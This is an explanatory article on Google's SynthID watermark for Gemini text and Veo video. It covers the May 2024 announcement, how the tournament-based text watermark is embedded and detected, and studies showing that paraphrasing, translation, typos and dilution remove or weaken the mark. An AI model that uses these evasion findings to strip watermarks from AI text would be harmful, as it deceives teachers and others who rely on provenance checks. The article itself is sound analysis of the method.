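# Google's May 2024 Extension of SynthID Watermarking to Gemini Text and Veo Video

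## What Google announced in May 2024

SynthID is a family of digital watermarks that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, builds for AI-generated content. Each watermark is a hidden signal that a system places in content when producing it, and that a matching detector can find later. On 14 May 2024, at its annual developer conference I/O, Google extended SynthID from images and audio to text from its Gemini chatbot and video from Veo, a video generator it unveiled the same day. Google DeepMind's blog post *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives the details. It appeared alongside a broader post on responsible AI by two executives.

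### Watermarks, classifiers and metadata

Watermarking competes with two other ways of finding out where content came from. One is a classifier, a model that uses statistical patterns to sort content into human-made and AI-made. Its great advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the company whose model produced the content, but it can misjudge anyone's writing. In the May post, Google DeepMind said that classifiers often do well only on particular tasks and sometimes label text as AI-generated when it isn't. Even correctly identifying an image as synthetic does not reveal which system made it, as DeepMind researchers noted in a 2025 paper on the image watermark, summarised by the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

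The other alternative is metadata, information that travels in the file next to the content. The main standard for AI content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Its Content Credentials attach a cryptographically signed record of how someone made and edited a file. The record can hold a lot of detail, and the signature exposes tampering. But anyone can discard the record, and PPC Land notes that taking a screenshot is enough to do it. Metadata is even less reliable for plain text, because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind.

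A watermark is part of the content, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a passage, so copies carry it too. It holds far less information than a signed record, and it exists only in content that a company chose to mark. In May 2024, a positive result from SynthID's detector was therefore evidence that a Google tool had produced the content. A negative result showed very little, because a person or another company's model might have written the text, or someone might have rewritten Gemini's output.

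### From images to text

Google had been promising watermarks since I/O in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was building its models "to include watermarking and other techniques from the start", according to IPTC (2023), the body behind a photo metadata standard.

Two months later Google turned the promise into a pledge to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight voluntary commitments by Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the fifth, the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content", as well as tools or programming interfaces for determining whether a particular item came from their own system. The mark should identify the service or model that created the content, but need not identify the user.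 The commitment does not mention text.

SynthID appeared about five weeks after the pledge, on 29 August 2023. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) introduced it as a beta for a limited number of customers using the image generator Imagen on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google had trained two neural networks together. One changed an image's pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, and the other scanned for the change and reported one of three results: detected, possibly detected or not detected. Gowal and Kohli wrote that the mark survived filters, colour changes and JPEG compression but "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". They named audio, video and text as possible next steps. Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023) connected the launch to the technology companies' pledge.

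Google extended SynthID to audio in November 2023, with the music model Lyria. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) explains that SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time, and adds the watermark there.

Google's White House commitments already covered marking or otherwise documenting AI video, at least from models powerful enough to fall within their scope. The text watermarking announced in May 2024 went beyond those commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Google got 100% on watermarking and provenance, and 76.7% overall. The watermarking score used four yes-or-no indicators: marks for audio, marks for visual content, tools for checking content,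 and work with industry on a common framework. None of them concerned text. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Google's perfect score is therefore no evidence about the text watermark, and only modest evidence about the rest of its work in this area.

### What the DeepMind post claimed

The extension was limited to particular products. For text, Google DeepMind named the Gemini app and website, which were open to the general public, but did not mention the programming interface that other developers use to build on Gemini. For video, it promised to mark, from that day, everything that Veo generated in VideoFX, an experimental tool that turns a written prompt into a clip. Few people could use VideoFX at launch. Iljic and Yim (2024), in *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*, described a private preview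 that began in the United States with a waitlist, and Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators* restricted Veo to "select creators".

The text watermark slightly shifts the odds of each next word as the model writes, and the video watermark alters the pixels of every frame. Google DeepMind claimed that it could do this "without impacting the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generation, but offered no measurements. The claim is plausible for the accuracy of text, at least, because the system makes fewer adjustments where changing the wording could make an answer wrong. Google DeepMind admitted that this makes the watermark harder to detect in responses to factual prompts, such as a question about the capital of France.

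Google DeepMind also acknowledged other limits. It wrote that thorough rewriting or translation could greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet for identifying AI generated content". Google DeepMind's earlier product page, *SynthID*, already contained the words "not a silver bullet" when the tool covered only images and audio.

More importantly, Google DeepMind conceded that the text technique "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries like cyberattackers or hackers", though it expected the technique to make malicious use harder. Yet the same post opens with misinformation and phishing as its example harms. Phishers are motivated adversaries, and one who knows about the watermark can rewrite the email or use a model that doesn't add one. The watermark should help most when nobody tries to remove it, such as when a student pastes in Gemini's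 answer unchanged or people repost a clip until its origin is lost.

Google DeepMind did not say how often the detector is right. Its post gives neither the true positive rate (the share of watermarked items that the detector flags) nor the false positive rate (the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags). The post's only figure is in a promotional illustration, where a draft email with some words highlighted in blue appears above the line "Probability of being watermarked: 99.9%". That is a score for one sample email, so it cannot be used to work out an error rate.

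An example with invented numbers shows why the rates matter. Suppose a school receives 10,000 essays, 5% of them watermarked, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the 500 watermarked essays and 95 of the 9,500 others, so roughly one accusation in six is false. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, that falls to about one in 48. Google DeepMind criticized classifiers for this kind of error but gave readers no way to check whether its own detector made fewer. A later version of the product page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, adds that the text technique works on as few as three sentences and is more accurate on longer text, but it doesn't give a rate either.

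Google DeepMind planned to publish its evidence for the text watermark in a "detailed research paper" that summer. It also planned to open-source the watermark that summer through its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a set of guidance and tools for developers. Google announced no such plans for the video watermark.

### SynthID as a responsibility measure

Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote the companion post. *Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI* (Ibrahim and Manyika, 2024) lists the SynthID extension among ways of improving Google's models and protecting against their misuse. The item before it is "AI-Assisted Red Teaming". Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In the AI-assisted version, Google trains AI agents to compete with each other at this, an idea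 it took from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The planned open-source release and Google's membership of C2PA follow SynthID in the list. A good part of the post is about LearnLM, a family of models for education.

Manyika made the same case on stage, late in a keynote of almost two hours. According to the transcript on Coconote, he said that Imagen 3 and Veo make more realistic images and videos, that people might misuse these to spread misinformation, and that SynthID makes such content easier to identify. He announced the extension to text in the next sentence, without giving a separate reason for it.

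Grouping these measures together makes some sense, but they serve different purposes. Red teaming is meant to reduce the harmful output a model produces. A watermark doesn't make a deceptive video any less deceptive, and it helps only if someone later runs a detector on the video. Google seems to have understood this. *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a Google report from the same month, called the company's watermarking tools "still nascent and case-specific" and a first step, and said many services would have to work together before users could learn how content was made.

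### First press coverage

Most reporters relayed Google's account. The first reports in The Verge, Engadget, Dark Reading, Infosecurity Magazine and Axios quoted no one outside Google, and their writers did not ask for an error rate.

Engadget's coverage came closest to challenging the announcement. *Google expands digital watermarks to AI-made video and text* (2024) raised "significant questions" about whether watermarks alone protect people against deceptive content, since researchers had shown that they can be easy to evade. It still described detectable content as an important first step. In Engadget's *Google I/O 2024 live updates* (2024), a reporter found the text watermark especially interesting because AI text is so common and in some ways harder to detect than images or video. The live blog also expressed surprise that Google discussed responsibility so late in the keynote, after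 the "fiasco" with Gemini's image generator earlier that year.

Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) repeated Google's stated limits and asked whether competitors such as Microsoft and Meta would adopt the technique or develop their own. I think this was the best question anyone in the press asked, because a watermark in Gemini's text doesn't help identify text from other models.

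Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president who co-led the work, told Axios that SynthID works by "specifically changing the AI generated content" so that it remains detectable.

The Verge's *Google’s invisible AI watermark will help identify generative text and video* usefully contrasted SynthID with C2PA's metadata, but did not assess how well either works. It also attributed the SynthID announcement to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but the transcript shows that Manyika made it. In *Google's AI Watermarks Will Identify Deepfakes*, published on the cybersecurity site Dark Reading, Shah (2024) mostly repeated Google's post and Manyika's remarks. Shah added that the watermarks let people trace documents to their original sources, which is more than Google had claimed. The detector estimates whether text came from a Google model, and does not identify a person or an original document.

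Some readers raised objections in the comments on Slashdot's *Google's Invisible AI Watermark Will Help Identify Generative Text and Video*, an excerpt from the Verge article. One asked whether another AI could simply reword the marked text. Another remarked sarcastically that the "bad guys with their non-Google models" would surely watermark their deepfakes too.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Expands Synthetic Content Watermarking Tool to AI-Generated Text* restated the method and Google's caveats but made two errors. It described the technique as labelling text "without altering it", although the technique works by altering the choice of words. It also wrote that a language model always generates the token (the word or piece of a word) with the highest probability score. Google DeepMind had written only that higher-scoring tokens are more likely to appear. The difference matters because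 SynthID depends on the model having more than one token to choose from.

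## How the text watermark is written and detected

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, the part of SynthID that marks text, changes how the software picks the token without changing the model. Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in October 2024, and other researchers have since restated and analysed it.

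Earlier watermarks also used a secret key to steer the choice of tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then raised the odds of the green ones, which distorts the model's probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to preserve the probabilities on average, but *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model using his method gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt. SynthID-Text also preserves the probabilities on average, but it leaves some randomness in the answers.

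### Choosing a token by tournament

For each new token, the software first computes a seed by feeding the secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, a formula that scrambles its inputs into a random-looking number. *Watermarking* (2026) gives four as the usual number of preceding tokens. The same key and tokens always produce the same seed, so anyone who holds the key can recompute it later, but nobody can predict it without the key.

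The software uses the seed to compute a score, called a g-value, for every possible next token. In the standard version, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The software repeats this several times, in what the developers call layers, and each layer has its own set of g-values. The key is a list of numbers, one per layer, according to *SynthID Text*, Google DeepMind's guide to its reference code. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), published when the model-sharing platform launched the tool with Google DeepMind, recommends 20 to 30 numbers.

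*On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes the next step, a tournament with any number of layers, m. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, so a likely token usually appears several times. With three layers, it sorts eight candidates into four pairs and keeps the token with the higher layer-one g-value in each pair. Ties are broken at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their layer-two g-values, and compares the last two tokens on their layer-three g-values. The software adds the final winner to the text and starts again with a new seed.

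A full tournament with thirty layers would require more than a billion candidates for every token. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that produces the same result by adjusting the model's probabilities one layer at a time, after which the software needs to draw only once.

### One layer worked by hand

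Suppose a model has written "The sky this morning was" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "clear" 0.2. The tournament has one layer, so it consists of a single match between two candidates. Let P be the total probability of the tokens that score 1.

A token that scores 0 can win only when both candidates score 0. If the model gave it probability p, its probability becomes p(1 − P), where P is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. A token that scores 1 beats any token that scores 0 and has an even chance against another that scores 1, so its probability becomes p(2 − P). If only "grey" scores 1, P is 0.3, and the probability of "grey" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, while those of the other two tokens are multiplied by 0.7. If "grey" scores 0 and the other two score 1, P is 0.7 and the probability of "grey" falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

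| Token | Model's probability | Only "grey" scores 1 | Only "blue" and "clear" score 1 | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| grey | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| clear | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last column matches the model's own probabilities because every assignment of scores has a mirror image in which the 0s and 1s swap places. A token that gets p(2 − P) under one assignment gets pP under its mirror image, and the average of those is p. The key makes every assignment equally likely, so the tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. Researchers call a watermark with this property non-distortionary. The property also holds for many layers, because each layer preserves the average of the one before. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the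 watermark stronger but no longer guarantees that the average probabilities stay the same.

The guarantee applies only to a single token, averaged over the key's random choices. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, stress that it does not cover what happens under one fixed key. In the example, a company whose key gives "grey" the only 1 will see "grey" about half the time after those four tokens, although the model preferred "blue". If the same four tokens kept recurring in one answer, the software would bias the choice in the same way each time. SynthID-Text therefore uses ordinary sampling when a context repeats, and the detector skips those places. Sander and colleagues explain that this safeguard extends the guarantee to the probability of a whole response, though still as an average over keys.

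A non-distortionary watermark can still be detectable. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a statistical test that detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B from the model's outputs, without the key.

### Detecting the mark

The detector needs the text, the key and the rules for splitting text into tokens, but not the prompt or the language model. At each position, it recomputes the seed from the previous four tokens and looks up the g-values of the token that appears there. The simplest version averages all the g-values. People writing without the key can't favor tokens that score 1, so human writing averages about 0.5. Watermarked text averages higher because tokens that score 1 tend to win their matches. Changing a word alters the scores around it, so editing weakens the watermark.

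The size of the lift depends on how widely the model's probability is spread across tokens. If both candidates in a match are the same token, the winner scores 1 half the time, as it would without the watermark. If they differ, the winner scores 1 whenever either candidate does, which raises the chance from 1/2 to 3/4. The chance that they are the same is the sum of the squared token probabilities, so the expected lift in one layer is (1 − sum of p²)/4. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *More Haste, Less Speed*.

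For the sky example, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the lift is 0.155. Watermarked text with that much choice at every step would average 0.655. When the model gives one token a 99% probability, as it might after "The capital of France is", the lift is only about 0.005.

A detector needs enough tokens to distinguish a lift of this size from chance. The average of T coin tosses typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.5/√T. Dividing the lift by that figure gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text's score exceeds the chance average. Over 200 tokens and one layer, the sky-like text has an expected z-score of about 4.4, which unmarked text would reach roughly six times in a million. The text with 99% certainty has an expected z-score of 0.14, which unmarked text would exceed 44% of the time. That text would need nearly 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel,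 to reach an expected z-score of 4.4.

This is why the watermark is weaker on factual prompts, as Google DeepMind admitted in May 2024, and why the company said it works best on long and varied responses. Researchers call the amount of real choice a model has entropy, and it depends on the model's settings as well as the subject. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID and two other watermarks at several temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's picks are. Signals were generally weaker at low temperatures, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token.

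More layers give the detector more coin tosses to count, but each layer adds less than the last. Chen and colleagues proved that a layer of watermarking can only reduce the expected entropy left for the next. In the sky example, averaging over all eight ways of scoring the three words, the expected lift falls from 0.155 in layer one to about 0.142 in layer two. After enough layers, one token holds nearly all the probability, so further layers have almost no effect. Chen and colleagues found that weakening every layer slightly, by mixing in some of the original probabilities, improved detection. On Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-3B, at 150 tokens, it raised the share of marked texts detected from 75.1% to 79.7%.

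Their experiments also give the kind of error rate that Google left out of its announcement. With 30 layers and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard SynthID-Text caught 75.1% of marked texts at 150 tokens and 93.8% at 250. On the open model Mistral-7B, it caught 73.1% and 91.9%. Google DeepMind's result, as Omidi and colleagues restate it, was 85% at a false positive rate of 1%, on 400-token answers from Gemma-7B, against 73% for the best rival method. The models and prompts were different, which may explain why longer texts and a looser threshold gave a lower detection rate than the 250-token tests. The entropy calculation shows how much such differences can matter, and none of these figures is for Gemini.

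### Mean, weighted and Bayesian scores

Google DeepMind's code offers three ways to decide from a text's g-values whether it is watermarked, including a plain mean and a weighted mean. The plain mean counts all layers equally, even though the late layers, where little choice remains, contribute mostly noise. Omidi and colleagues proved that as layers are added, the plain mean's detection rate rises to a peak and then falls, eventually to the false positive rate, at which point the detector is useless. The weighted mean reduces this problem by counting the early layers more heavily.

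Both kinds of mean need a threshold suited to the text's length, because the scores of short texts vary more around 0.5 by chance. With one layer and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula in Omidi and colleagues gives a plain-mean threshold of about 0.58 for 200 tokens and 0.66 for 50. At 50 tokens, the sky-like text, with its average of 0.655, would go undetected slightly more than half the time. A later version of the guide, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), recommends calculating thresholds for specific text lengths.

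The Bayesian detector learns from examples how strong the signal usually is in each layer. It then compares how likely the observed g-values would be in marked and unmarked text, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Google DeepMind calls it the more powerful option. Omidi and colleagues' analysis supports this, since extra layers never lower its detection rate, although the benefit levels off and the extra layers require more computation. The Bayesian detector also takes more work to set up, because each key needs its own trained detector and Hugging Face recommends at least 10,000 examples.

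Sander and colleagues refused to use the Bayesian detector in their comparisons, objecting that its score comes with no guarantee about false positives, which matters if someone might be accused because of it. They also found that it did much worse on kinds of text missing from its training data. With a mean score, the behaviour of unmarked text follows from the coin tosses, whoever wrote it. An operator can therefore set a threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 texts without collecting any essays, and a writer with an unusual style runs no extra risk. This is an advantage over the classifiers that Google DeepMind criticized in May.

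They work at Meta and were presenting a competing watermark. They were wrong to say that the Bayesian detector is not open-source, because Google DeepMind's repository contains the code. Their point about guarantees is fair for the unadjusted score, but this can be fixed. The Bayesian score is also computed from g-values, which behave like coin tosses in unmarked text however the detector was trained. Omidi and colleagues use this to derive an approximate threshold for any chosen false positive rate. The detector's poor performance on unfamiliar text is harder to fix without retraining.

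The Bayesian score is the probability that a text carries the watermark only if marked texts are as common where the detector is used as they were in its training data. Suppose half the training examples were marked, and a teacher gets a score of 0.9 for an essay in a school where 5% of essays are marked. The evidence multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 19, so the real probability is about 32%. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell who works on text watermarks, made the general point in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* that teachers and other users have to "think about the probabilities in a sophisticated way".

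### The claim of no lost quality

The *Nature* paper supplied some of the measurements missing from Google DeepMind's claim in May that the watermark does not reduce quality, accuracy, creativity or speed. The main evidence came from a live experiment on Gemini's users. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* reports that Google randomly routed prompts to either the ordinary chatbot or one that added the watermark, for about 20 million interactions. Users could give each response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. PPC Land adds that this result was for the non-distortionary setting.

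The design is good because random routing should make the two groups of prompts alike, and the users were ordinary people with their own questions. The size also helps, although users don't rate all of the 20 million responses. If they rated only 1% of them, split evenly between the two versions, and 80% of the ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference would still be only about a third of a percentage point. If the watermark had made Gemini noticeably worse in general, the ratings would probably have shown it.

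Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of quality. Each user saw only one version of an answer and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who asks for a date they don't know won't know to mark down a wrong answer. An overall average can also hide a drop in quality in a small category, such as poetry or computer code.

Google DeepMind also ran a smaller study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma-7B, not Gemini, side by side. They rated qualities such as factual correctness, helpfulness and grammar, and again showed no significant preference. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) independently tested the open-source version on two open models with 500 prompts. A judge called most pairs a tie, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 0.501 and 0.515, where 0.5 means no preference. Turning on the watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning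 the model with a different random seed did. In an informal quiz described in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke found that 73 readers picked out the marked answer 3.4 times in ten on average, when guessing would give 3.3.

There is less evidence on accuracy, but the theory is reassuring. SynthID-Text cannot distinguish facts from style. It has almost no effect on the capital of France, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". When the probability is split between two dates, the tournament treats them as it would "blue" and "grey". Averaged over keys, this makes a wrong date no more likely. With one fixed key, however, it can favour the same wrong date for every user whose answer reaches that point through the same four tokens. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side comparisons of single answers are unlikely to reveal this pattern.

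The same problem affects creativity, if creativity includes variety between answers. A fixed key narrows the choice at each step, and more layers narrow it further, so repeated answers to one prompt can be more alike. Ratings of one answer at a time don't measure this. Sander and colleagues treat variety and detectability as a trade-off, which they traced by varying the number of SynthID-Text layers from 2 to 20.

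The claim about speed is close to true. Sander and colleagues timed a ten-layer version on five open models of different sizes. On the smallest, picking a token took 0.61 milliseconds with the watermark and 0.37 without it, but the model needed 21.4 milliseconds to compute the probabilities, so the watermark slowed generation by 1.1%. It slowed the largest model by 0.4%.

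## How well the text watermark survives editing

In its May 2024 post, Google DeepMind wrote that the text watermark performs well when someone crops a passage, changes a few words or paraphrases it mildly. It warned that the watermark works less well after thorough rewriting or translation, and on prompts that leave little choice of wording, such as a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. The post gave no figures and did not say how much paraphrasing counts as mild. Four research groups have since run tests on open models with publicly available code, and their results confirm these warnings more firmly than the claim that the watermark survives light editing.

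### Why one changed word affects five scores

With the four-token seeds in Hugging Face's example settings, replacing one token disturbs five scores. The replacement token never won a tournament, and the detector computes the wrong seed for each of the next four tokens, so the scores at all five positions go back to averaging 0.5. The other scores stay the same because each seed depends only on the four preceding tokens. A watermarked paragraph that is moved whole therefore loses only the scores of its first four tokens.

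Scattered edits do much more damage than concentrated ones. Rewriting 20 tokens in a row spoils 24 positions, but making the same number of changes at every fifth token of a 100-token passage spoils nearly all of it. If the changes fall at random, a position keeps its score with probability (1 − e)⁵, where e is the share of tokens replaced. This probability is 59% when an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, 17% at three tenths and 3% at half.

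In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase watermarked text. It changed "These gases trap heat in the atmosphere, leading to a warming effect" to "These gases trap heat in the Earth's atmosphere, causing it to warm." Eight of the original twelve words remain. If each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, only two of them ("in" and "the") still follow the same four words.

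### Cropping, small edits and dilution

None of the four groups tested cropping separately, but Google DeepMind's claim about it is sound. The remaining tokens keep their seeds, except for the first four, so the main effect is that the detector has less text to analyze. Chen and colleagues' tests at 150 and 250 tokens give an idea of how much the shorter length affects detection.

The claim about changing a few words also holds, though the margin can be thin. Nemecek and colleagues generated five texts with Google's open model Gemma-2-9b-it, and their unedited scores averaged 0.520. In a larger test on the same model, a threshold of 0.515 gave a false positive rate of about 1% for texts of up to 200 tokens. By the formula above, replacing five random tokens out of 200 would lower an average of 0.520 to about 0.518, which is still above the threshold. Replacing 16 would lower it below the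 threshold, to 0.513.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the watermark against many kinds of small edit in *Watermark under Fire*. They had the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct summarise the findings of research papers. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of the unedited texts. Introducing contractions such as "I'm" cut the rate to 93.5%, substituting synonyms cut it to 91.9%, and putting everything in lower case cut it to 85.6%. Typing errors cut it to 32.1%, since a wrong letter can break a word into several different tokens, and swapping words around cut it to 41.5%.

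Synonym replacement did surprisingly little harm to the watermark in another set of tests, reported by Han, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*. The tests used the small open model Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, with 200 watermarked and 200 human-written texts, each 200 tokens long. At a nominal replacement rate of 70%, the detector still caught 82% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the human-written ones. If 70% of the tokens had really changed, only about 0.2% of positions would have kept their scores, and detection would have been impossible. The detector probably succeeded because the software replaced words with the top guess of BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and that guess must often have been the original word. The test is therefore weak evidence for the "strong robustness" to synonyms that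 Han and colleagues report.

Google DeepMind's list leaves out dilution, such as when a student pastes one paragraph from Gemini into their own essay. Liang and colleagues detected 82.9% of documents in which a single watermarked passage made up a quarter of the text, but only 3.9% when it made up a tenth. The watermarked tokens keep their scores, but the human-written tokens lower the average towards 0.5. With ten times as much human text as watermarked text, the z-score falls by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. Scoring each paragraph separately would help, but each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm.

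### Paraphrasing

In their five-text test, Nemecek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.52, the default in the public toolkit MarkLLM. Four of the five originals passed, but none of GPT-4o's five paraphrases or five summaries did. Those four passed by at most 0.007, so the results reflect how close the scores were to the threshold more than how often paraphrasing removes the mark.

The larger test by Nemecek and colleagues is much better evidence. It used 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts from Gemma-2-9b-it, with a threshold set from the unmarked ones. They edited the texts with Dipper, a paraphrasing language model that Liang and colleagues and Han and colleagues also used. Dipper has separate settings for how much it changes the wording and the order. The table gives all three groups' Dipper results, along with results for translating a text into another language and back into English.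 The Qwen figures are from Liang and colleagues, the Gemma figures from Nemecek and colleagues and the Sheared-LLaMA figures from Han and colleagues.

| Model | Edit | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 99.8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Dipper, wording 20 | 65.4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Dipper, wording 40 | 49.8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | To French and back | 23.2% | 1% |
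| Gemma-2-9b | None | 86.6% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9b | Dipper | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | None | 100% | 0% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Dipper, wording 5 | 91.5% | 16% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Dipper, wording 10 | 92% | 12.5% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Dipper, wording 10, order 5 | 89.5% | 23% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | To French and back | 67.5% | 15.5% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | To Italian and back | 76% | 11% |
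| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | To Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | To Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% |

The detection rates for Sheared-LLaMA aren't comparable with the others, though they look far better, because Han and colleagues did not hold the false positive rate fixed. For each edit, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances catching marked texts against raising false alarms. Because half of their texts were marked, F1 favors thresholds that flag many texts. In their dilution test with ten times as much human text, the chosen threshold caught 99.5% of marked texts and flagged 53% of human ones. Later in the paper, they report 43.5% for the human texts in the same test, which suggests that these rates are unstable.

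The tests closest to "mild paraphrasing" used Dipper at wording settings of 5 and 10. Part of the signal survived, since the detector flagged watermarked texts six or seven times as often as human ones. But it also wrongly flagged one human text in eight, which makes it useless for most purposes, and Han and colleagues give no detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for these edits. At a setting of 20, which Liang and colleagues describe as paraphrasing 20% of the text, the detector missed about a third of watermarked texts.

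Nemecek and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to paraphrase 250 watermarked Gemma texts while keeping the order of ideas, all the information and roughly the same length. The detection rate fell from 82% to 6.8%, at a false positive rate of about 1%, because detection depends only on intact runs of five tokens and few remained. Most readers would still call such a paraphrase mild, since it says the same things in the same order. Google DeepMind's claim is true if "mild" means leaving most of the wording alone, but an ordinary request to an AI model to rephrase something changes much more than that.

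Gemma's texts were harder to detect even before editing, so the gap between the Qwen and Gemma results under Dipper probably reflects the strength of the original signal as well as the paraphrasing settings. Stronger paraphrasers can reduce detection further. Liang and colleagues found that one round of rewriting by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every watermark they tested it on, although several of their additional experiments left out SynthID-Text.

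Other designs survive rewriting better but have drawbacks. Liang and colleagues also tested a watermark that favours the same fixed list of tokens at every position, so edits can't disturb any seeds. It still caught 97.6% of texts at Dipper's wording setting of 20 and 92.1% after translation to French and back. But this constant preference is the kind of bias that SynthID-Text avoids by changing the scores at every step. Han and colleagues propose combining SynthID-Text with a watermark tied to the meaning of the preceding text. With Dipper's wording setting at 5, their version caught 93.5% of marked texts and flagged 3% of human ones, but it took more than twice as long to run.

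### Translation and factual answers

Translation damages the watermark at least as much as Google DeepMind warned. Liang and colleagues detected fewer than a quarter of watermarked texts after translating them into French and back. In Han and colleagues' test with Chinese, the detector flagged 67.5% of watermarked texts and 22.5% of human texts. They describe this as only slightly better than random guessing, which is too harsh, because guessing would flag both kinds of text equally often. They used a small translation model and found that poorer translations damaged the watermark more, so a better translator might preserve more of it.

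All these tests translated the text back into English, which can restore some of the original phrases. Google DeepMind's warning was about text that stays in the new language. Hardly any run of five tokens could survive there, apart from an occasional name or number, so the detector should find almost no trace of the watermark.

Its warning about factual answers follows from the entropy calculation in the previous section. None of the four groups compared SynthID-Text on factual and open-ended prompts, but Liang and colleagues made that comparison for the green-and-red watermark developed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The detection rate was 99.3% on summaries of research papers and about 93% on question answering. The Qwen figures in the table also come from summaries, so they were measured on text in which a watermark is easier to detect.

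### Why a forensic study detected only 20% of unedited texts

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark results could meet US courts' standards for scientific evidence. They generated 30 watermarked texts with Gemma-2-9b-it, and the detector recognised only six before any editing. Nemecek and colleagues had detected 86.6% of texts from the same model.

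The main reason is the length of Tamim and Khan's texts, which were 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. With 30 layers and an unweighted average, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate rises from 0.515 at 200 tokens to 0.530 at 50. Tamim and Khan used a weighted average and also required about 0.53. None of Nemecek and colleagues' five unedited Gemma texts scored that high.

The other 24 texts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, a range that Tamim and Khan labelled "uncertain". The label is misleading because unmarked text scores 0.5 on average, so most human writing would also score in this range. A score in this range meant that the detector had found no good evidence of a watermark.

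Tamim and Khan's main result is that paraphrasing removed the mark in 58 of 59 paraphrases of the same six texts. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rewrote each text up to 15 times, and the researchers kept the versions that were close enough to the original in meaning but different enough in wording. Six short texts are too few to give a reliable removal rate, although the result agrees with the much larger test by Nemecek and colleagues.

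The low detection rate before editing is more informative. This version missed four in five unedited texts of forty words, which is about two or three sentences. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* repeated Google's claim that the technique works on as few as three sentences.

### How far the results apply to Gemini

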